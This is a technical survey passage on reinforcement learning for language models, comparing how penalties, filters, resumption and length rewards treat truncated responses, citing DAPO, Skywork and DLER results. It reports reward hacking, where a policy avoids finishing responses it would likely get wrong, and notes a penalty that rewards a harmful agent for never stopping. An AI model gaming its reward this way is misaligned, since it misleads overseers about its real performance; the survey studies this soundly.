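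The −0.5 penalty lies within the range of scores for finished attempts, so it deters running on when the agent would otherwise behave well but rewards it when the agent would otherwise behave badly enough to score below −0.5. For example, an agent that violates every criterion gets −1 if it finishes, but −0.5 if it makes the same harmful tool calls and never stops. In a check on 200 training tasks, finished and unfinished attempts together averaged about 0.52 on harmless tasks, 0.48 on sensitive ones and −0.30 on harmful ones. The average attempt on harmful tasks, which make up 2,000 of the 2,353 in the training set, thus scored only 0.2 above the penalty.

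Training with RUBAS still improved safety considerably. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues' comparison method gives unfinished trajectories the same −0.5, but scores finished ones 1 or −1 according to a safety classifier's verdict. It reduced Qwen3-8B's risk only to 26.0%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the comparison method collapsed into repetitive text or missing tool calls in all three runs, while training with RUBAS did not collapse. Because both methods use the −0.5, it cannot explain RUBAS's better results, and the difference must come from how the two methods score finished trajectories. The ablations reweight or remove parts of the rubric, but they never change the −0.5.

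*MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without its penalty rule. The model takes an image, a question and two to four candidate answers, writes out its reasoning, and picks the best answer. The original reward was 0.9 for a correct choice plus 0.1 for correct formatting. After training on examples with long reasoning, the model improved only slightly in reinforcement learning, and the formatting reward levelled off or fell. Most responses with formatting errors were repetitive or contained excessively long reasoning, sometimes without end.

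Pi and colleagues then gave a reward of zero to every response above a maximum length, and a maximum of 1,024 worked best. With this rule, the formatting and accuracy rewards both rose steadily on validation data. The rule is an example of a more general one in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which keeps the ordinary reward up to a length limit and replaces it with a constant $\rho$ (here zero) beyond that limit.

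Zero is a sound constant here because it is the lowest possible reward. Even a correctly formatted random guess among four answers earns $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325$ on average. But the original reward already gave zero to responses that never reached an answer, so the new rule mainly affects overlong responses that contain a correct answer, reducing their reward from as much as 1 to 0. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a strict length limit than for a missing-EOS penalty. Pi and colleagues also present the comparison only as training curves, without benchmark results for the model trained under the old rule.

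### Whether the penalty makes responses too short

A fixed penalty punishes running into the cap and does nothing to punish stopping too soon. Suppose the policy can stop now and expect a score of $m_S$, or continue and expect $m_L$ if it finishes, with probability $q$ of reaching the cap first. Under replacement, stopping now is better if

$$q > \frac{m_L - m_S}{m_L - c}$$

If the longer answer is worth 2 and the shorter one 1, giving truncated answers a constant score of −1 makes it better to stop early once the risk of truncation exceeds one third. With a constant of −10, the threshold falls to about 8.3%. A harsher constant deters truncation more reliably, but it is also more likely to make the model shorten good answers. Deducting 1 from the reward model's score instead would not make the shorter answer better in this example if truncated answers scored 2 on average, because the deduction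 is no larger than the gain from the longer answer.

Ziegler and colleagues' rule guarded against early endings by not counting a full stop before token 16. The EOS version has no such minimum. An earlier paper, *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017), used the opposite rule. It penalised the end-of-sentence token when an output was shorter than the reference text, because its sampling method otherwise favoured short outputs.

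Huang and colleagues' results show no sign of premature stopping. Their policies generally wrote longer summaries after PPO despite the penalty, perhaps because the reward model's preference for longer summaries outweighed it. Where responses do become shorter, another possible cause is PPO's KL penalty, which adds up over tokens. A run without the missing-EOS penalty would help to separate these effects, but neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report one. The query rewriter in the previous section comes closer to such a comparison, but its developers added penalties for truncation and length at the same time.

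The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the closest measured case of possible harm, from training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a context of about 8,000 tokens. Truncated responses got a reward of 0, the same as wrong answers. At the start of training, about 40% of responses were truncated. Overall accuracy rose during training, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply in the first 100 steps and then recovered slightly.

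A drop in accuracy among finished responses may mean that the policy has learned to answer before it has finished reasoning, but it can also happen harmlessly when the policy starts finishing more responses to harder problems. Suppose 60 of 100 responses finish at first, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. Later, another 30 finish, mostly on harder problems, and 12 of them are correct. Accuracy among finished responses falls to 63%, although no answer has become worse and the number of correct answers has risen from 45 to 57. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing accuracy on the same problems before and after training, with a length cap high enough for nearly every response to finish.

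## Truncated responses on checkable tasks: count as wrong, leave out or continue

A mathematics problem with a known answer can be scored by checking the final answer, without a learned reward model. A truncated solution usually has no final answer, so it gets the same reward as a wrong solution, even if its reasoning was sound and another 500 tokens would have finished it. Training then discourages every token of that reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this as noise that can confuse the model about which reasoning is valid. Its first remedy is overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the training loss.

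How much sound reasoning a cap cuts off depends on the policy. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured response lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. Correct responses averaged 7,634 tokens and wrong ones 19,420. A cap of 8,000 tokens would therefore stop many responses that would have been wrong, but also a good number that would have been correct. Part of the gap probably comes from hard problems, which make responses longer and more often wrong. Length is likely to be a weaker sign of error among responses to the same problem, which are what GRPO compares.

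### One group under three rules

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to one problem. Three are correct, two are wrong and three are truncated. A correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The table gives the GRPO advantages under three rules.

| Rule | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each truncated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count truncated responses as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
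| Remove them before normalising | +0.82 | −1.22 | no update |
| Set their advantage to zero after normalising | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and its standard deviation 0.48. Removing the truncated responses leaves a group of five with a mean of 0.6, so correct answers are closer to the mean and wrong ones further from it. If the software instead computes the advantages from all eight responses and then sets the truncated ones to zero, the remaining five add up to 3 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77, or about +2.32, rather than zero. This pushes up the probability of finished responses overall, and since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, it pushes down the probability of unfinished ones.

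Both forms of filtering penalise hitting the cap less than giving a wrong answer. Suppose that the policy, partway through a solution, has a probability $q$ of being correct if it finishes. Before division by the standard deviation, its average advantage is $q - b$ if it finishes, where $b$ is the mean reward that the software subtracts, and 0 if it runs until the cap. Training therefore favours finishing only if $q$ exceeds $b$, which is 60% if the software removes truncated responses before computing the mean and 37.5% if it zeroes their advantages afterwards. If truncated responses count as wrong, finishing is never the worse choice.

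A similar calculation applies to training as a whole. Let $p$ be the probability that a response finishes and $m$ the average reward of finished responses. Ignoring the standard deviation and any weighting by length, the average update for one prompt is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{count as wrong:} &\quad p\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla p \\
\text{zero afterwards:} &\quad p\,\nabla m + (1-p)\,m\,\nabla p \\
\text{remove first:} &\quad p\,\nabla m
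\end{aligned}$$

The $\nabla m$ term improves the answers in finished responses, and the $\nabla p$ term makes finishing more likely. In the example, $1-p$ is 3/8, so zeroing afterwards keeps 37.5% of the push towards finishing, while removing truncated responses first keeps none.

Papers often use the name "overlong filtering" without specifying which of the two they mean. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, specifies that an episode that exceeds its turn or token limit still counts towards the group's baseline but adds nothing to the loss, which is the third rule. Its filter does not apply to infrastructure timeouts. *DAPO* describes its filter only as masking the loss of truncated samples, which would also fit the third rule. The corresponding option in TRL is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

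### What Skywork's split reveals

The developers of Skywork-OR1 compared all three rules, starting from the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B model, with 16 responses per group and a context of about 8,000 tokens. To interpret the results, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* splits training accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{training accuracy} = \text{share of responses that finish} \times \text{accuracy among finished responses}$$

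The split assumes that every truncated response scores 0. Some invented numbers show how the factors can move in opposite directions.

| Policy | Share finished | Accuracy among finished | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| After learning to finish more often | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |
| After learning to finish less often | 40% | 85% | 34% |

The second policy scores higher than the first, but it may be no better at mathematics; the score may be higher only because fewer of its responses are truncated. Similarly, in Skywork's main run, which counted truncated responses as wrong, training accuracy rose during the first 100 steps mainly because the truncation rate fell sharply. *PAEC* reports a similar fall in truncation during training and attributes it to the policy adapting to its token budget.

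The third policy looks best to anyone who checks only finished responses. When Skywork's developers removed truncated responses before normalising, accuracy among finished responses kept rising while the truncation rate also rose and overall training accuracy fell. They say this appears to be a form of reward hacking. The formulas above suggest it can happen because the policy can raise its average reward among finished responses by failing to finish the ones it would probably get wrong. Zeroing the advantages after normalising gave results between those of the other two rules, as the formulas predict.

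With a context of 32,000 tokens, all three rules led to the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Counting truncated responses as wrong shortened the model's average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. The model did not permanently lose the habit of long reasoning, since both its response length and its accuracy rose in later stages with longer contexts. The developers therefore did not filter out truncated responses in their final recipe.

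*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a more severe version of the problem with PPO. A PPO pipeline can filter truncated responses out of the policy's update, the value function's update or both. If it filters both, the value function learns the expected reward of finished responses only. Subtracting that prediction has the same effect as removing truncated responses from a GRPO group first, and the paper derives the last of the three formulas for this case. If the pipeline filters only the policy's update, the value function still learns from every response, as in the rule that zeroes advantages afterwards.

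They trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens:

- With both updates filtered, the reward of finished responses improved while the truncation rate approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low.
- With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- With only the policy's update filtered, the overall reward was highest and training was the most stable, although truncation still spiked near step 160.

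Filtering both updates also increased truncation on mathematics problems. Skywork's experiment and this PPO experiment use different algorithms, tasks and caps, so their agreement is good evidence that truncated responses should at least count in the baseline. Without any filter, however, Skywork's run was stable and efficient, while the PPO run was neither.

### Experiments that favour filtering and experiments that don't

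*DAPO* reports the best-known gain. Its developers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, adding techniques to plain GRPO one at a time. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% |
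| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
| + replacement of prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Soft overlong punishment is a deduction that grows as a response approaches the cap. Filtering produced the second-largest gain in the list, but it was the first technique added, when the baseline was weakest. Because the table is cumulative, it cannot show how much accuracy the complete system would lose without filtering. *DAPO* also reports that filtering made training more stable, so some of the six points may come from avoiding a poor run rather than from better treatment of sound but truncated reasoning.

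In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested filtering at several caps while training a 7-billion-parameter model in four mathematics stages. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially hit the cap. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost absent at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained without filtering did better. The table compares the two final models on mathematics (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench), with test-time limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

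| Benchmark | With filtering, 32K / 64K | Without filtering, 32K / 64K |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% / 72.4% | 71.4% / 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% / 64.5% | 63.5% / 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% / 53.5% | 53.5% / 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% / 45.7% | 48.0% / 48.7% |

The harm on mathematics is small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 between two models could easily be chance. The gap also shrinks to 0.6 when the models may write 64,000 tokens, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finishing within the limit. On the newer programming benchmark, the gap is about three points at either limit and harder to dismiss as chance, though each rule was tested in only one training run.

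A similar pattern appears in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests common reinforcement learning techniques one at a time in the same software. Filtering improved Qwen3-8B models substantially at a cap of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. Compared with the unfiltered policy, the filtered policy wrote shorter responses at the 8,000-token cap but longer ones at 20,000.

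Two other groups found no benefit even with short caps. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model at Microsoft to solve mathematics problems using Python, with caps of 8,000 and then 12,000 tokens. Filtering out truncated responses did not improve the model and increased their share. When the team went back to counting them as wrong, spikes in the truncation rate subsided within a few steps. They list filtering among their unsuccessful attempts but give no figures.

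Chen and colleagues tried the technique early, under the name overlength response masking. They wanted to avoid scoring reasoning whose quality they could not judge. Responses became somewhat longer, fewer of them finished, and accuracy fell. Their other methods of encouraging length, such as rewarding it directly, lengthened responses more.

### Whether the cap and repetition explain the disagreement

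The size of the cap does not seem to fully explain these results. Filtering helped at 8,000 tokens in two of these studies and lost its value as the cap rose. But Skywork's developers saw no gain in accuracy at 8,000 tokens, using a model of the same size and original base as NVIDIA's. *DAPO* reported a large gain with a cap of at least 16,384 tokens, where the others found little. NVIDIA's stages also differed in more than their caps. The first used fairly easy problems, the last two used mostly hard ones, and each stage started from the model the previous one produced.

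A better explanation is how long the policy's responses are relative to the cap. Shang and colleagues' policy averaged about 1,000 tokens at the start and about 4,000 by the end of the first stage, so a response that reached 8,000 tokens was unusual and had probably gone wrong. NVIDIA's policy averaged over 5,000 tokens at the start of its 8,000-token stage, so the cap probably interrupted many ordinary solutions until training shortened the average to about 4,000. The same cap was therefore much tighter for NVIDIA's policy in the early steps. Filtering should help more under a tight cap, because truncated responses are more often sound.

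Liu, Liu and colleagues searched truncated responses backwards from the cutoff for repeated text and labelled a response as repetitive if the amount exceeded a threshold. Repetition or a failure to stop accounted for more of the truncated responses at 20,000 tokens than at 8,000, where more were extended reasoning. This supports Shang and colleagues' explanation for the rise in truncation. If truncated responses are mostly loops, filtering them out removes the only signal that discourages looping.

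The two groups nevertheless report opposite effects of filtering on repetition. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that when they trained an instruction-tuned policy without filtering, repetitive responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones. With filtering, that share fell and stayed low. They suggest that filtering helped the policy learn when to end a response.

However, their measure is a share of truncated responses, while Shang and colleagues refer to the total number. Suppose that without filtering, 10 of 100 responses are truncated and six of those are repetitive. With filtering, 20 are truncated and eight of those are repetitive. The repetitive share of truncated responses falls from 60% to 40%, although the number of repetitive responses rises from six to eight. Both observations could therefore be correct, and logging repetitive responses as a share of all responses would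 help to check this.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also found truncated responses that had scored 1. Weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer and then kept writing aimlessly until the cap, and the checker accepted the answer. Skywork's split does not hold for these responses. "No filtering" rewards the whole response, including the aimless part, instead of counting it as wrong, and filtering would remove that reward. Two pipelines with the same cap and filter can therefore get different results if one checker accepts an answer anywhere in the text and the other requires a finished response.

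Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried to filter only the truncated responses worth protecting. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems. Their method sets the advantage of a response to zero, after normalising, only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has reached the cap.
2. The checker has not found it incorrect, so it is either correct or incomplete.
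3. Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
4. A random draw selects it, with a probability that the developer sets.

A looping response therefore keeps its negative advantage. Filtering every truncated response raised accuracy faster at first than using no filter, but accuracy then fell rapidly. Conditional filtering was more stable than either and ended with higher accuracy. Filtering also made responses longer. With a selection probability of 30%, length grew about as fast as with complete filtering, and higher probabilities brought the final length closer to the cap.

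This is the most direct evidence that selective filtering can work better than an all-or-nothing rule. It doesn't show that the repetition test is responsible for the improvement, because the random draw also leaves many ordinary truncated responses penalized. The full training method, which also chooses the sampling temperature differently, reached 23.3% on LiveCodeBench with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.4% for a baseline with neither change.

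The repetition test is also narrow. If the code compares the two blocks of 128 tokens exactly, it detects a loop only when the loop's length divides 128. It would detect a repeated passage of 64 tokens and keep the penalty, but it would treat one of 50 tokens as ordinary reasoning. Shang and colleagues tried a broader, common method that looks for repeated sequences of words, but it flagged useful work, such as two similar tool calls that used different inputs to verify a result. Model accuracy fell, and they abandoned the method.

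Tight caps and repetition together explain much of the disagreement, but not *DAPO*'s gain under a generous cap or Skywork's lack of one under a tight cap. How the filter was implemented could explain some of the rest. Shang and colleagues describe overlong filtering as discarding truncated responses without giving them a reward. If their code did this before normalising, nothing in the update favoured finishing, and truncation could have risen even without loops. Liu, Yang and colleagues also describe masking the whole sample without assigning a reward, so the same uncertainty applies to their results.

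### Raising the cap or giving partial credit

Filtering can also discard most of the training data. *What Broke & Why* describes a run with TRL's filter turned on in which a large fraction of responses were legitimately long and hit the cap. Too few finished responses remained in each group for their rewards to differ, and the policy stopped improving. For example, if a group has three correct and five truncated responses and the software removes the truncated ones before computing advantages, the remaining three all have the same reward and every advantage is zero. The training loss did not reveal the cause. The developers raised the cap so that good long responses could finish, and concluded that the filter had hidden the fact that the cap was too short.

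Raising the cap is the simplest fix when sound responses are being cut off, but it uses more memory and time and lets looping responses waste more tokens. TRL's logs help show whether the cap is too short. Hugging Face lists separate measures for the share of truncated responses, the average length of finished ones, and the share of samples whose group has no variation in reward. If finished responses average close to the cap and many others hit it, the cap is probably cutting off ordinary work. If finished responses are short, a developer should read some truncated ones before raising the cap.

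*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) keeps the cap short but puts several problems in each prompt. The reward is the share of problems that the policy answers correctly before the cutoff. Suppose four responses to a prompt with three problems are all truncated, after two, one, one and no correct answers. Their rewards are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so their advantages before any scaling are +1/3, 0, 0 and −1/3. With one problem per prompt, four responses cut off before the answer would all get a reward of 0 and provide no training signal.

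This works only if the checker accepts answers from an unfinished response and the pipeline does not filter out truncated responses. The responses in a group must also differ in how many answers they get right, since four responses with one correct answer each would again give no signal. The paper therefore recommends tracking the share of groups whose rewards vary, and warns against relying on average reward or the truncation rate alone. A policy that earns more by reaching later problems may also learn to rush the early ones. The method is hard to apply to a single long task with no smaller answers to check, such as a difficult proof.

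### Resuming unfinished responses

A pipeline can also save a truncated response and let the policy continue it in a later training step. Moonshot AI used this approach, which it calls partial rollouts, to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. If a solution needs 20,000 tokens and the policy may write 8,000 per step, the policy writes 8,000 tokens in each of the first two steps and the last 4,000 in the third. The checker then scores the complete solution. The other responses don't have to wait for the long one to finish, which can save considerable time because, as *DAPO* notes, the few longest responses typically determine how long the generation phase takes.

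If a resumed response eventually ends, its reward reflects an actual answer, so the pipeline doesn't have to choose between counting the truncated response as wrong and leaving it out. But by the third step, training has updated the policy twice since it wrote the first 8,000 tokens. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it, so the software has to store the original probabilities along with the text. The more the policy has changed, the less reliable these old tokens are as training data. Training only on the newest segment reduces this problem, but then the early reasoning, which may contain the decisive idea, gets no credit.

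A looping response will not end however often the policy resumes it, so resuming still needs a total limit, and the developer has to decide what reward a response gets when it reaches that limit. Kimi k1.5's developers also used a repetition detector to stop loops early, but it is difficult to tell a loop from careful checking. The experiments described above compare penalties with filters, so they provide no evidence on whether resuming would train a better policy than either.

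### Estimating the value at the cutoff

Older research on reinforcement learning offers a way to assign a reward without waiting for the end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) studies agents such as simulated robots, which developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps. It distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that only make training convenient. In the first case, running out of time is a real outcome, and the agent should receive the remaining time as an input so that it can plan. In the second, the task could have continued past the cutoff, so treating the cutoff as an ending trains the value function on incorrect values.

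For the second situation, they add the predicted value of the final state to the last reward:

$$\text{target at a real ending} = r, \qquad \text{target at a cutoff} = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state at the cutoff, $V$ is the value function, and $\gamma$ is a factor, often close to 1, that discounts later rewards. A reasoning model usually gets its only reward at the end, so a truncated solution would receive the predicted probability that the policy would reach a correct answer if it could continue.

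If the predictions for the three truncated responses in the earlier group of eight are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the group's mean reward becomes 0.54. A correct response then gets an advantage of +1.09 and a wrong one −1.27, while the truncated ones get +0.38, −0.09 and −1.03. Training slightly encourages the response with a prediction of 0.7 and discourages the one with 0.1 almost as strongly as a wrong answer. A fixed penalty or a filter would treat all three truncated responses the same way.

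Predicting whether a truncated response would have ended correctly is difficult. GRPO has no value function, so it would need an additional model to make the prediction. Another option is to sample several continuations from the cutoff and use the share that end correctly, but this requires generating much of the text that the cap was meant to avoid. Resuming a response once is the same estimate with a single continuation, which takes the least compute.

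PPO has a value function, but its training data may give it the wrong target. Zhou and colleagues train theirs on the actual rewards of all responses, including truncated ones. Just before the cap, it should therefore learn to predict the reward of a truncated response, which is usually low. That prediction works as a baseline, but it doesn't estimate what the solution could have earned with more room. A value function trained only on finished responses predicts the reward of responses that end in time, so it will probably be too optimistic about one that has started to loop. An overestimate at the cutoff rewards the model for not finishing. Using Nikulkov's forecasts to score truncated responses carries the same risk.

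*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies a related idea to coding agents, whose attempts can take many steps. Its method, CER, uses a rubric to predict the final outcome of an attempt from its early steps, so training doesn't have to wait for the tests. Two comparison methods that used test results had to discard substantially more groups of attempts because every attempt in the group had the same reward. Attempts tended to become shorter with CER and longer with the other two methods. This suggests that predicted rewards don't necessarily encourage longer attempts, although a rubric may also directly favour tidy, efficient work.

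Pardo and colleagues' distinction also gives a reason to change the rule during training. An 8,000-token cap in an early stage is usually there to save computation, and the finished model will be allowed to write much more. Truncation is then a poor sign of failure, so there is a case for filtering truncated solutions, resuming them or estimating their value. In the last stage, the cap may equal the limit that users will face, in which case a solution that exceeds it does fail. NVIDIA's results fit this reasoning, since filtering helped at 8,000 tokens and seemed to hurt at 32,000, which was also the standard limit in the tests. Skywork's results suggest that penalizing truncation early may do no lasting harm if later stages let the policy write longer solutions again.

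## Penalties that grow with length and the cap as a penalty

With a fixed penalty or a filter, length doesn't affect the reward until the response reaches the cap. A correct solution that ends one token before the cap receives the full reward, so the reward doesn't reflect how close the response came to being cut off. Some developers therefore start the deduction before the cap. Others have rewarded length or deliberately set the cap below the length the policy would otherwise use.

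### Deductions that start before the cap

*DAPO* introduced the best-known version, soft overlong punishment:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the length cap, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the zone before the cap in which the deduction grows. The developers set the cap at 20,480 tokens and the zone at 4,096, so the deduction starts after 16,384 tokens. They apply the deduction to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

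| Length | Deduction | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A truncated response usually has no answer, so it gets −2. A correct response that ends just before the cap gets about 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. That ordering depends on the scale of the correctness reward. If wrong answers scored 0, a correct answer near the cap would only tie with a short wrong one.

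Unlike a fixed penalty, this deduction can give finished responses different scores based on their length. A correct response of 18,432 tokens scores lower than one of 16,000, so training can shorten responses before any of them reach the cap. Adding the deduction raised accuracy from 38% to 41% in the cumulative comparison described earlier.

GRPO's normalisation can magnify a small deduction. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, three are short, and the fourth is 410 tokens into the zone. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, which gives the fourth response an advantage of −1.73. A deduction ten times as large would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *DAPO*'s full method avoids this case by discarding prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. In a group with two wrong answers, the same small deduction changes the advantages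 only slightly.

The formula depends only on length, so a solution that needs 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, as does one that is complete after 10,000 but repeats its checks for 8,432 more. *APR* (2026) objects to whole-response length penalties for this reason, arguing that they can remove necessary reasoning steps along with redundant ones.

Several methods try to reduce the damage by allowing more length on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same kind of linear zone, but multiplies the deduction for a correct response by $s^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct response to a problem solved in a quarter of attempts loses a quarter of the full deduction. Truncated responses always get the full deduction, so the policy can't gain by using up its budget. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compares lengths only among correct responses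 and applies more pressure to shorten them when the pass rate is high. Both methods adjust for the problem's difficulty regardless of what the extra tokens contain, so they are also more lenient toward padding on hard problems.

### Rewards that rise with length

Some developers have made the opposite choice and paid the policy for longer responses, hoping to encourage more thorough reasoning. Chen and colleagues tried this reward for mathematics:

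$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it with a cap of 3,072 tokens. Response length rose quickly, and by step 54 the truncation rate was 52.9%. Accuracy fell severely.

This outcome is unsurprising given the formula. A response that runs to the cap without an answer gets a reward of 1, while one that stops after 768 tokens gets, on average, 0.25 plus its probability of being correct. Running into the cap therefore gives a higher average reward on any problem where that probability is below 75%. Even when the policy is likely to be right, the highest reward goes to a correct answer just before the cap, so ordinary variation in length pushes many responses past it.

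Xin and colleagues replaced the linear bonus with one that rises and then falls. With $x = L/L_{\max}$ and the peak at $p$, normally 0.5, it is

$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[6pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

| Length | Linear bonus | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 768 tokens | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,536 tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
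| 2,304 tokens | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3,072 tokens | 1 | −1 |

The reward increases by 1 if the response has a valid mathematical expression in its answer box. Without a valid expression, the total reward can't exceed 0. A response that hits the cap before giving an answer therefore gets −1, while a well-formatted response of 1,536 tokens gets 2.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, which does not depend on whether the answer is correct, averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for training on correctness alone. More than half of that gap comes from two problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024, so it is weak evidence that length is the better signal. Across six base models, the corrected reward did better than correctness on three and worse on three.

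The linear reward included correctness and the corrected one did not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the bonus's shape. A more informative test changed only $p$, and peaks at 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the cap gave similar accuracy. With $p = 1$, the bonus never falls, and responses grew quickly to the cap even though the last quarter of the length adds only 0.06. With $p = 0.1$, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise. The exact peak seems to matter little as long as the bonus starts to fall before the cap and leaves enough room for reasoning.

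### The cap as the only length penalty

Under an ordinary correctness reward, a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. If truncated responses count as wrong, a cap makes the reward depend on length without any extra formula. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule with a preset length limit to shorten responses.

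Earlier models trained with this rule often lost accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA attribute this to the optimisation rather than the rule. They trained two small reasoning models with a cap of 4,000 tokens and identified three faults in the optimisation.

The first is GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. If only one of 16 responses finishes with a correct answer, it gets an advantage of 3.87, although it may have finished in time by luck. Liu, Dong and colleagues still subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that were 0.4, the advantage would be 2.34. In their experiment, the change improved accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length.

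Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. The proof that noisier rewards cause more bias assumes that the average of one over the standard deviation rises with the noise, but that average falls. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) also found little difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. But their truncation rates were far lower, so the problem may only matter under a very tight cap.

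The second fault is the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The tokens that hit this limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the limit from 20% to 28% kept the policy's responses more varied.

The third fault is a lack of useful comparisons. At the start of training, all 16 responses scored 0 on nearly half the prompts, mostly because of truncation. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of prompts. Liu, Dong and colleagues discard both kinds of prompt and sample others. Without this filtering, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens despite the cap of 4,000, apparently because easy problems dominated the policy's training. With filtering, response length fell and then rose as harder problems became solvable within the cap.

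The table compares the models before and after training, with a test limit of 32,000 tokens. Length is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | AIME 2024, before / after | Average length, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 29.8% / 34.4% | 10,499 / 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 55.4% / 55.6% | 7,747 / 2,405 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, 8B | 66.4% / 63.5% | 5,996 / 2,735 |

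Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried more elaborate penalties with the same optimisation. They traded length against accuracy in different ways, but none clearly beat truncation on both. Truncation also used less compute, because generation stops at the cap, whereas the other penalties require the full response.

The 8-billion-parameter model lost almost 3 points on AIME despite a looser cap of 6,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the accuracy by adding only part of the weight changes to the original model, but this brought the average length back up to 3,237 tokens.

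Shortening the 7-billion-parameter model's answers left its average accuracy unchanged but narrowed its range of solutions. When each model had 16 attempts at every AIME problem, the original solved 83.3% of the problems at least once and the shortened model solved 75.2%. The shortened model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but these took less time than the original's 16 (85 seconds against 221). The shortened model is therefore the better choice when time is limited and a checker can pick out the correct answer.

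The comparison with the starting model also doesn't show what the same training could have achieved with a higher token limit. *SIRI* (2025) argues that length penalties and strict token budgets inevitably reduce performance compared with full-length training. Khatri and colleagues provide some support for this. When they raised the generation limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training progressed more slowly, but the pass rate it was approaching rose from 61% to 64.5%. That gain is larger than the 2-point margin they use for differences between runs. Plain truncation can therefore preserve a model's accuracy but lose some of the improvement that reinforcement learning would otherwise bring.

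### Interrupting the response

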